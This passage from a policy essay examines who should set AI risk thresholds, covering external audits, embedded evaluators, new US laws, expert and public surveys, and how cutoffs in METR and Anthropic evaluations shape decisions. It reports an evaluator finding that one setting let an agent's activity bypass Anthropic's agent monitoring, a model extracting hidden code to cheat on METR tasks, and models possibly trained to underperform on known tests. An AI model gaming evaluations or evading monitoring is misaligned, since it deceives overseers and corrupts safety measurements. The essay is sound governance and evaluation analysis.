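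Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has yet written a detailed and widely accepted set of criteria for such audits. Existing regulations contain few substantive standards to audit a company against. Until governments or standards bodies supply them, auditors have to rely mostly on the company's policy or their own judgement.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the next level, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for this do not exist yet.

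Embedded assessment gives evaluators the deepest access. They would use the company's internal systems, read its records and question its staff, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Charnock and colleagues want the assessment to run continuously, with evaluators publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the missing details affected their conclusions.

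Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes the case for this access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 supports the general point. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day of hearing about it.

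But the three areas that Charnock and colleagues consider essential are how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intend. They mention capability tests only in an appendix, as a possible extension. An embedded evaluator might therefore find serious faults in a company's safeguards without judging whether a model had reached a capability threshold. The access would still help with that judgement, because outsiders could see when the company's testers stopped trying to improve a score and which assumptions they overlooked.

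Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among more organisations than the other two groups do:

1. Lawmakers decide which risks and uses of AI need an outside evaluation.
2. Standards bodies write the requirements and specify acceptable methods.
3. An oversight body licenses evaluators for particular kinds of work.
4. Evaluators bid for each job with a written plan, and a fund administrator picks one. The company can object that the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks expertise, but cannot choose a different one.
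5. The evaluator tests the system and reports what it found.
6. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about the findings.

Kalkar and colleagues describe the findings as "evidence, not verdicts". If a company and an evaluator disagree about access, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can also report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by withholding information. Whether such a report would delay a release depends on who bears the burden of proof.

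This design keeps experts furthest from the value judgements, but most of the organisations it needs don't exist. It could also be slow, because each finding covers one version of a system in one kind of use, and a new version needs another review.

### What the new laws require

Illinois has the strongest requirement of the US states that have legislated on independent evaluation. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to pay for outside audits from 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement that a developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Under this wording, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether its thresholds are strict enough.

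California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut's law, passed in May, gives the state more control over the criteria. It sets up a pilot in which up to five organisations assess AI systems against risk standards that the state writes.

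Congress is considering stronger measures. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to lawmakers. Under this bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake. Evaluators would have unusual power over the outcome, because they would have to decide what counts as imminent.

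### What companies promised and did

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise.

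On 29 September, several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The article says questions about the evaluators' funding, access and reporting remained open. Neither Amodei's promise nor this wording gives evaluators a say in setting thresholds.

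Anthropic has carried out part of its promise. It first named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team has begun work with employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is also working with the company as an evaluator.

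In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that METR's six-person team cannot audit a leading AI company. He says the team would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and some things would go unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

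OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, which were weaker than Altman's promise.

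An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows how much these terms matter. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days there in July and August examining the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, except for an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

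Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

### Who should judge self-improvement

The argument for an outside judge is especially strong for OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself. A model is Critical if it provides a superhuman research agent or speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. Critics say this is too permissive, because six months at that pace would produce two and a half years' worth of progress before the threshold was met.

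The critics also doubt that anyone could tell when a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's framework does not specify how many months count as "several", how to compare one generation of models with the next, or which test would identify a superhuman researcher. They say that even the best-measured trend in AI progress is uncertain by a factor of about three. OpenAI would have to interpret this ambiguous evidence while its income depended on continuing development. The critics say that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities before its release, but that none assessed its capacity for self-improvement.

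They would have an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and would make the threshold measurable by basing it on METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Development would halt when the horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference.

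Either part could be adopted without the other. An outside judge would be less tempted to read doubtful evidence in the company's favour, whatever the number was. Choosing two months is a value judgement about how close to self-improving AI is too close, and the critics admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. But they assume that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months. If so, raising the limit from two months to four would delay the halt by only about that long, so agreeing on what to measure may matter more than agreeing on the exact figure. Measuring the horizon would be hard, though, because testers would need tasks that take people months and records of how long people took.

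METR has already disagreed with a developer about a related risk. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on confidential material from the company, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The review shows that an outsider with access can find a company's argument inadequate after the company has accepted it, though it does not show that the risk was high.

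METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule Anthropic. Gyges argues that the company can revoke any authority METR has over it, and rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks because those supervisors represent a regulator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. In Apollo's design, evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's safety claims, so the developer would still choose what to claim.

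### Experts whom nobody elected

One objection to giving evaluators more authority is that nobody elected them. Their expertise, like a developer's, gives them no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

The small number of experts makes this worse. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that many evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with company employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. If most evaluators agreed on a cutoff because they had similar values, outsiders could easily mistake their agreement for a technical finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that could expect business from audits, including METR and Apollo.

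Supporters can point to some public backing. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom in which 56 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to develop guardrails for AI. Fathom has itself promoted independent verification. People can also trust experts in general without consenting to a particular level of risk.

A better answer is to let elected institutions make the value judgements and have experts apply them. Brundage and colleagues would have a government give final approval to the auditing standards. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. They also concede that no design can guarantee value-free evaluation, and ask evaluators to state their value judgements openly.

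Even this division leaves experts with considerable discretion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, concludes that who builds and validates a risk model cannot be cleanly separated from technical choices about its structure and evidence. Suppose a legislature decided that no AI model may raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than 1 in 100,000. Experts would still have to choose which routes to an attack to include and whose estimates to use, and those choices could put the same AI model above or below the limit.

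### When a test becomes a standard

Evaluators can also gain influence over thresholds without anyone giving it to them. Researchers design tests to learn about models, but if companies and regulators all adopt one evaluator's test, its pass mark can become the working standard for an acceptable model. The researchers who chose that mark may never have meant it to settle how much risk society should bear.

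Brundage and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people tend to pursue it for its own sake. A developer could train a model to do badly on familiar questions about dangerous biology but leave most of its dangerous knowledge intact. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to agree not to keep an auditor's questions or train on them. Some questions would have to stay secret anyway because they could help an attacker, but secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate what the test measures.

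Kalkar and colleagues point out that wide use does not make a test valid. They want separate institutions to check the methods, much as nuclear regulators check computer predictions of reactor behaviour against experimental data. For a biology test, such a check might compare models' scores with how much each model helps novices in a laboratory. If the scores were a poor guide to that help, a cutoff based on them would be too, even with an impartial evaluator.

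Standards also take years to change, while AI models change within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting its methods change, and having an oversight body inspect auditors' work. The oversight body could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two reached different conclusions from the same evidence, the oversight body would have to find out whether one had made a mistake or they had weighed missed dangers and false alarms differently.

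## The case for asking the public and those at risk

If two auditors disagree because they weigh missed dangers and false alarms differently, more testing won't show which of them is right. A virologist can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but has no special authority to say how many deaths would be too many. Supporters of public involvement conclude that the people who would bear the risk should help decide how much of it to accept.

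Elected governments already have some claim to decide for their citizens. But voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, so election results are almost no guide to how much AI risk they would accept. Finding that out means asking them, for example through surveys, public consultations or citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and discuss a question before voting on it.

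### Decisions that belong to the public

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that society has not yet agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own limits instead. They call this "subverting democratic processes". They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should calculate the risk but not make the decision, and he saw experts doing both as a sign of an autocratic society.

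Khlaaf and West criticise the use of safety cases for AI. In older industries, a safety case argues that a system meets an existing limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead sets a target on the basis of a safety case, so the company both chooses the target and argues that its model meets it. Khlaaf and West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to decide how many deaths society would accept and whom the limits should protect.

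Their claim that US limits for safety-critical systems came largely from broad democratic deliberation is harder to accept, because the FAA took its aviation limit from a calculation by British regulators. The Centre for Future Generations finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Starr himself proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, because people normally accept similar risks in everyday life. These precedents support decisions by public authorities more clearly than decisions by the public.

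Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, and they dismiss many worries about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That dismissal has been harder to defend since the Hugging Face breach. But their argument about who should decide doesn't depend on it, and the choice of limit matters more if the dangers are real.

### What a death count leaves out

Experts who estimate a risk usually count expected deaths. Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, argued in 1987 that this covers only half of what people mean by risk. He called the death rate "hazard" and everything else that people object to "outrage", and defined risk as the sum of the two. He thought the public gave too little attention to hazard, while experts gave "absolutely no attention to outrage".

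Sandman compared a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing all 5,000 people in one neighbourhood at some point in the next decade. Both cause 50 expected deaths a year, but he thought people would probably accept the first and certainly reject the second. The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier reflects a similar preference.

Starr noted that the distribution of harm matters too. One way of valuing harm is to count each further day that the same person is disabled as worse than the day before. By that measure, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the total number of days is the same.

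Sandman's other factors include whether people chose the risk, whether they can control it, whether it is fairly shared, and whether the authorities listen to them. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would rate poorly on all four. Yet the expected harm under the earlier formula would be the same if the victims had agreed to the risk.

Some of the factors are better reasons for a stricter limit than others. Consent and fairness are moral considerations. Sandman also includes familiarity and memorability, but an attack does not become worse because people can easily picture it. He treats all the factors as part of the definition of risk, which makes it hard to tell a considered objection from one prompted by a vivid memory.

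Public concern is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Sandman (1994), in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, puts the correlation between concern and actual harm at about 0.2, so differences in harm account for about 4 per cent of the variation in concern. The public can therefore add something that a death count lacks, but its level of concern cannot replace the count.

### What experts think about who should decide

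In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and Oxford asked experts who should set thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part and rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
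|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |

The two statements with the most support in the survey were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). These answers fit the low score for companies.

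The experts wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43), civil society (1.28), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). They were less enthusiastic about input from the general public (0.66).

They were neutral (−0.02) about basing risk thresholds on people's "revealed preferences", meaning the risks people seem to accept in activities such as driving. This result doesn't show whether they would support asking people what risks they would accept. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would accept a risk that someone else imposes on them. They moderately supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

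The survey represents AI policy circles better than experts in general. Of the people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Only about 127 answered the questions about who should set thresholds. Among those who gave their location, 61 per cent lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France.

The wording of the statement may also have raised support for the panels. The statement listed governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people as possible members, so many respondents were endorsing a role for their own kind of organisation. It did not specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed. Such a panel also differs from a citizens' assembly, because its members speak for organisations and are not drawn at random from the population.

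Another survey supports taking the decision away from developers. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about limits set by a third party that would halt development or deployment if crossed. Depending on the type of risk, between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that such limits would reduce it. But only 7.9 per cent of the sample came from industry, and the third party could be a regulator or an auditor rather than the public.

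Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on the OECD.AI website. Forty-five people took part, including prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. People who find such a consultation and comment on it are unlikely to resemble the general public.

### What the public says it would accept

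Most opinion surveys ask whether people feel worried or hopeful about AI, so their results don't provide a threshold. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), for example, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found mixed views about AI's risks and benefits.

An Australian survey of 933 people came closer to asking about acceptable risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

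- 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.
- Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

Only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. The "4,000 times" in the title compares the safety of flying with experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe, and is not a survey answer.

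The second and third answers contain rough value judgements of the kind needed to set a cutoff. By the earlier decision rule, someone who refuses a 1 per cent risk is treating the catastrophe as more than 99 times as bad as losing the benefits. Someone who would wait 10 years to reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points is treating the catastrophe as at least 222 times as bad as a year's delay (10 divided by 0.045). Some respondents may have refused to trade lives for any amount of benefit, in which case these ratios don't describe their views.

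The answers are also hard to reconcile. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44 per cent of the sample expected aviation-level safety but did not refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. They may have been thinking of everyday AI products in the first question and of accepting risk in return for great benefits to humanity in the second. Noetel, who is one of the survey's researchers and favours regulation, summarises the questions in his article without quoting them, so readers cannot check whether the wording influenced the answers.

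### Weights, not scores

Members of a citizens' assembly could weigh the two errors more directly by comparing how many dangerous models each cutoff in the earlier biology example misses and how many safe ones it flags. They could choose between these outcomes without knowing any biology. They would first need to hear about the possible consequences of each error, including from people whom a false alarm would harm, such as patients waiting for a medicine that the model could help develop. These patients are also at risk from the decision, though people debating catastrophe can easily overlook them.

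A majority vote by the assembly could not settle what a particular score means or whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. Both are questions of fact, and the first depends on how safe and dangerous models perform on the test.

The organisers would also have to combine the members' views. Suppose a third of the members think a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, a third think it is 4 times as bad, and a third think it is 99 times as bad. The median is 4, which gives a cutoff of 60. The mean is about 35, which gives a cutoff of about 49 and more than triples the number of false alarms. Because the mean gives the most worried members much more influence, the organisers should choose the method before anyone votes.

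### Knowledge, wording and time

Some of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give meaningful input. This is a good reason not to ask the public about test scores, but a weaker reason not to ask how much weight different outcomes should get. Very small probabilities are difficult, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Organisers can help by translating them into expected deaths per decade, though, as Sandman's two hazards show, this leaves out some of what people care about.

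Framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording, are harder to remove. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but wording can change results by much more. Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, found that people were less negative about AI when asked about its effect on them personally. The share who thought AI creates more problems than it solves was eight points lower in Victoria and nine points lower in South Australia and Tasmania.

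In the Australian question about a 10-year delay, people had to assume that the risk was 5 per cent, so their answers do not show whether they believed that figure or what they would say if the risk were 0.1 per cent. Researchers could ask about several levels of risk, describe the delay both as safety gained and as benefits lost, and publish the full range of answers. Policymakers could then see which conclusions depend on the wording.

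An assembly also costs money and takes months to organise. Companies revise their capability thresholds too often for an assembly to review every change. Instead, it could decide every few years what level of risk is acceptable, or how much weight to give each kind of error, and leave experts to turn its answer into cutoffs. The experts would still have the discretion described earlier, and the assembly would need some way to check that they had followed its decision.

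### People whom nobody asks

Surveys can reach people whom elections leave out. Australians cannot vote for the governments that oversee Anthropic and OpenAI, but researchers can still ask them what risk they would accept. But a worldwide survey would be expensive, and its organisers would have to decide how to combine the answers. They could count every person equally, which would let the largest countries dominate, or count every country equally, which would give a person in Iceland far more influence than a person in India.

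A company or government could also ignore the result. An Australian majority in favour of a 10-year delay has no legal force in California, so asking people abroad lets them express a view but doesn't allow them to refuse the risk.

Nobody can ask future generations, who would suffer most of the loss from a permanent catastrophe and inherit most of the benefits of a technology that arrived safely. Noetel reports that even a 50-year delay had majority support in Australia. Many of today's adults would not live to see the benefits after such a delay, so some respondents may have been thinking of later generations. Others may just have disliked AI. An assembly could appoint members to speak for people not yet born, but those members would have to guess how much risk those people would want others to take on their behalf.

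## How much the choices change results in AI tests

Asking an assembly how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms is worthwhile only if the answer would change some decisions. It changed many in the invented biology example, but it would change few in real tests if most models scored far above or far below any sensible cutoff. A different value judgement would have reversed some of the decisions in the published results from 2025 and 2026, but not others.

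### How reliable a model has to be

METR calculates the time horizon described earlier by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks that take a skilled person different lengths of time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, though METR can also use 80 per cent. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is almost 11 times the second, although both come from the same test of the same model.

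The required success rate can also change which model looks more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far behind Opus 4.5 at 50 per cent, with a horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, but slightly ahead at 80 per cent, with a horizon of 32 minutes.

The choice of required success rate is partly technical and partly a value judgement. A criminal who can attack a thousand computers and needs to break into only one could use a model that fails most of the time. Someone who gets a single chance, or who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, needs a more reliable model. Experts can investigate which of these describes real attackers, but someone still has to decide how likely success may become before a developer must add safeguards. With a two-hour cutoff, a developer would flag Opus 4.5 if the test required 50 per cent success and clear it if the test required 80 per cent.

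The choice of tasks is more technical, and it made less difference. METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The horizon at 50 per cent rose by 11 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 55 per cent for GPT-5, and fell by 57 per cent for one early version of GPT-4. Most of the new figures lay within the original margins of error, which for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so views about what kind of work matters could have influenced the selection. It had also measured how long people take on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and had to estimate the rest.

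### Whether cheating counts

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated detected cheating | Horizon at 50 per cent success | 95 per cent confidence interval |
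|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest, 270 hours, is more than 20 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, and the difference could matter to a policy. For example, the critics of OpenAI's framework described earlier wanted development to halt at a horizon of two months. At 40 hours a week, the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of work and the lowest is less than two days.

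Much of this choice is technical. A model that copies a hidden answer has shown that it can exploit a fault in a computer system, but not that it can do the days of work the task was meant to require. Counting the attempt as a success therefore overstates its ability at that work, while counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been harder. Testers could settle part of the question by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. Until they do, anyone acting on the results must choose which figure to rely on, and a person who worries more about missed dangers has reason to give the higher figures more weight.

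METR didn't rely on any of the three to reach its conclusion. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, it believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The treatment of cheating therefore didn't affect the conclusion, even though it changed the measurement enormously. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, however, because OpenAI provided some of the evidence in confidence.

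### Cutoffs in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish system cards to report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave numerical cutoffs for most of the tests. The most direct test was an uplift trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was then the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial with human participants.

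Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Graders from Deloitte, a consulting firm, scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25 per cent without a model, 42 per cent with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Opus 4. Anthropic reported the uplift as a multiple of the score without a model, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

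Anthropic's cutoffs were also multiples. It judged that an uplift of at least fivefold would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic attributed these numbers to its "threat analysis" but did not explain the calculation in the card or state when it had chosen them. It acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attack, and said it had kept a similar cutoff to be conservative.

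Anthropic's upper cutoff, which marked significant additional risk, was too high for any result in this trial to reach. The group without a model averaged 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative cutoff, a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible gain was 75.

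Opus 4's uplift was close enough to the lower cutoff that chance could have put it above. If the group without a model had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been about 2.9, above the acceptable level. That three-point difference is well within the margin Anthropic gave for the group's average, which was 13 points on either side.

By its own cutoff, then, Opus 4's uplift was acceptable. Anthropic nevertheless considered 2.53 too close to rule out the dangerous capability, and released the model with stricter protections. This was a value judgement, because it meant accepting a greater chance of a false alarm in order to avoid missing a danger. Other tests in the card also influenced the decision:

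| Test | Cutoff | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% flags it | 55% and 64% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| AI research tasks | Below 0.6 clears the model | 0.365 | 0.355 |

The cutoff for the 33 questions made a large difference. A model exactly as good as the experts would be expected to beat them on about half the questions, and both models beat them on 17. Anthropic described this as well below the level of concern, but a developer who worried about any model that matched the experts would have flagged both. Whether expert knowledge is enough to make a novice dangerous is partly a factual question, since an attack also takes practical skill, but how far to stay below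 the dangerous level is a value judgement. Anthropic also thought the scores were unreliable because they depended on human graders.

On the AI research tasks, by contrast, the exact cutoff made no difference. Anthropic had committed in advance to a cutoff of 0.6, and the highest score among the three models it compared was 0.440, from an older model. A developer twice as worried about missed dangers might have chosen 0.5 but would have reached the same verdict.

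Anthropic reused two of the cutoffs in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, calling them "benchmarks of notable capability". Opus 5 exceeded the 80 per cent mark on both virology tasks and scored 59 per cent on the questions where experts had averaged 22.1 per cent. These scores no longer affected how Anthropic classified the model. It treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, because it had already treated less capable models that way.

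For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because Claude Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged that model to be below CB-2 too, although without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The conclusion about Opus 5 therefore depended on an earlier judgement about how much help to attackers was acceptable.

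### When nobody can rule out danger

Anthropic's two May 2025 models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, had similar results on some tests, but the company placed the burden of proof differently. Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between the level that would clear the model and the level that would flag it. Anthropic noted that they were below the flagging level and kept its ordinary protections. For Opus 4, it noted that it could not rule out the danger and applied stricter protections. If Anthropic had required proof of danger for both models, the uplift trial would have been a strong argument for clearing Opus 4. If it had required every test to rule out danger, it would have applied the stricter protections to Sonnet 4 too.

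Biosecurity experts who questioned both models at length thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and that Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Their judgement makes the company's decision to treat the models differently defensible, but the numerical cutoffs did not determine that decision.

OpenAI's position also shifted during 2025. When it released its o3 model in April, it described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and had done well on the other. OpenAI still treated o3 as below the High threshold, but later that year it treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. A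 change in the burden of proof could explain the difference, but so could GPT-5's greater capability.

With Astra, the burden of proof had more effect on when OpenAI acted than on what it concluded. On 7 August 2026, the company could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it announced that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for positive proof before strengthening its safeguards, it would have reached the same classification but could have acted up to 25 days later, while a Critical model was in development.

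A false alarm would also have done relatively little harm here. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have restricted it needlessly for a few weeks and could then have relaxed the restrictions. By the earlier rule, a developer should act at a lower probability of danger when a false alarm would do less harm. A company could therefore reasonably accept "cannot rule out" as grounds for a temporary restriction and ask for stronger evidence before making it permanent.

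However, the phrase cannot be a complete rule. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show what a model can do but never the most it could do. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

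If testers can always have missed something, a developer that took "cannot rule out" literally would have to restrict every model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests might in principle give reassurance about misuse, because human attackers can only use the abilities they manage to draw out of a model. Evaluators would then have to be better at drawing out abilities than any likely attacker, and Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluators are not good enough. In practice, developers who use "cannot rule out" act only when their doubt exceeds some level. Estimating how much doubt remains is a technical question, but choosing that level is a value judgement, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has expressed the level as a probability.

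### A doubling that staff help to judge

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to test than its biological ones. The company gave two reasons for concluding that Opus 5 had not crossed it. It had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress attributable to AI, and the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Applying the first criterion requires deciding how to measure progress, how long a doubling must last to count as "sustained", and how to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

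These decisions mattered most for Mythos Preview, the subject of an Anthropic system card in April 2026. The company plotted its models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks and compared the rate of improvement before and after a chosen date. According to an online summary of the card, *Section 2*, the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the date, so this technical choice determined whether the rate had doubled.

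Anthropic decided that AI had not caused the acceleration, for four reasons:

- It could trace the gains to advances by human researchers.
- The index reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview, not the help that Mythos Preview itself would give.
- Its staff's estimated productivity gain, about fourfold, would not speed up progress by the same amount.
- Early claims of large contributions by AI had not held up when the company looked into them.

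The second reason also applies to claims that a new model is below the threshold. The index can't support those claims if it shows a model's effect only after the next models appear.

The third reason is arithmetically sound. Suppose AI makes half of research work four times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The whole project then takes 62.5 per cent of the original time, so progress is 1.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up two-thirds of the work fourfold, progress doubles. The conclusion therefore depends on what the fourfold figure covers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this is unclear to the public. Redwood still considers surveys of employees and managers one of the best available measures, especially for unreleased models.

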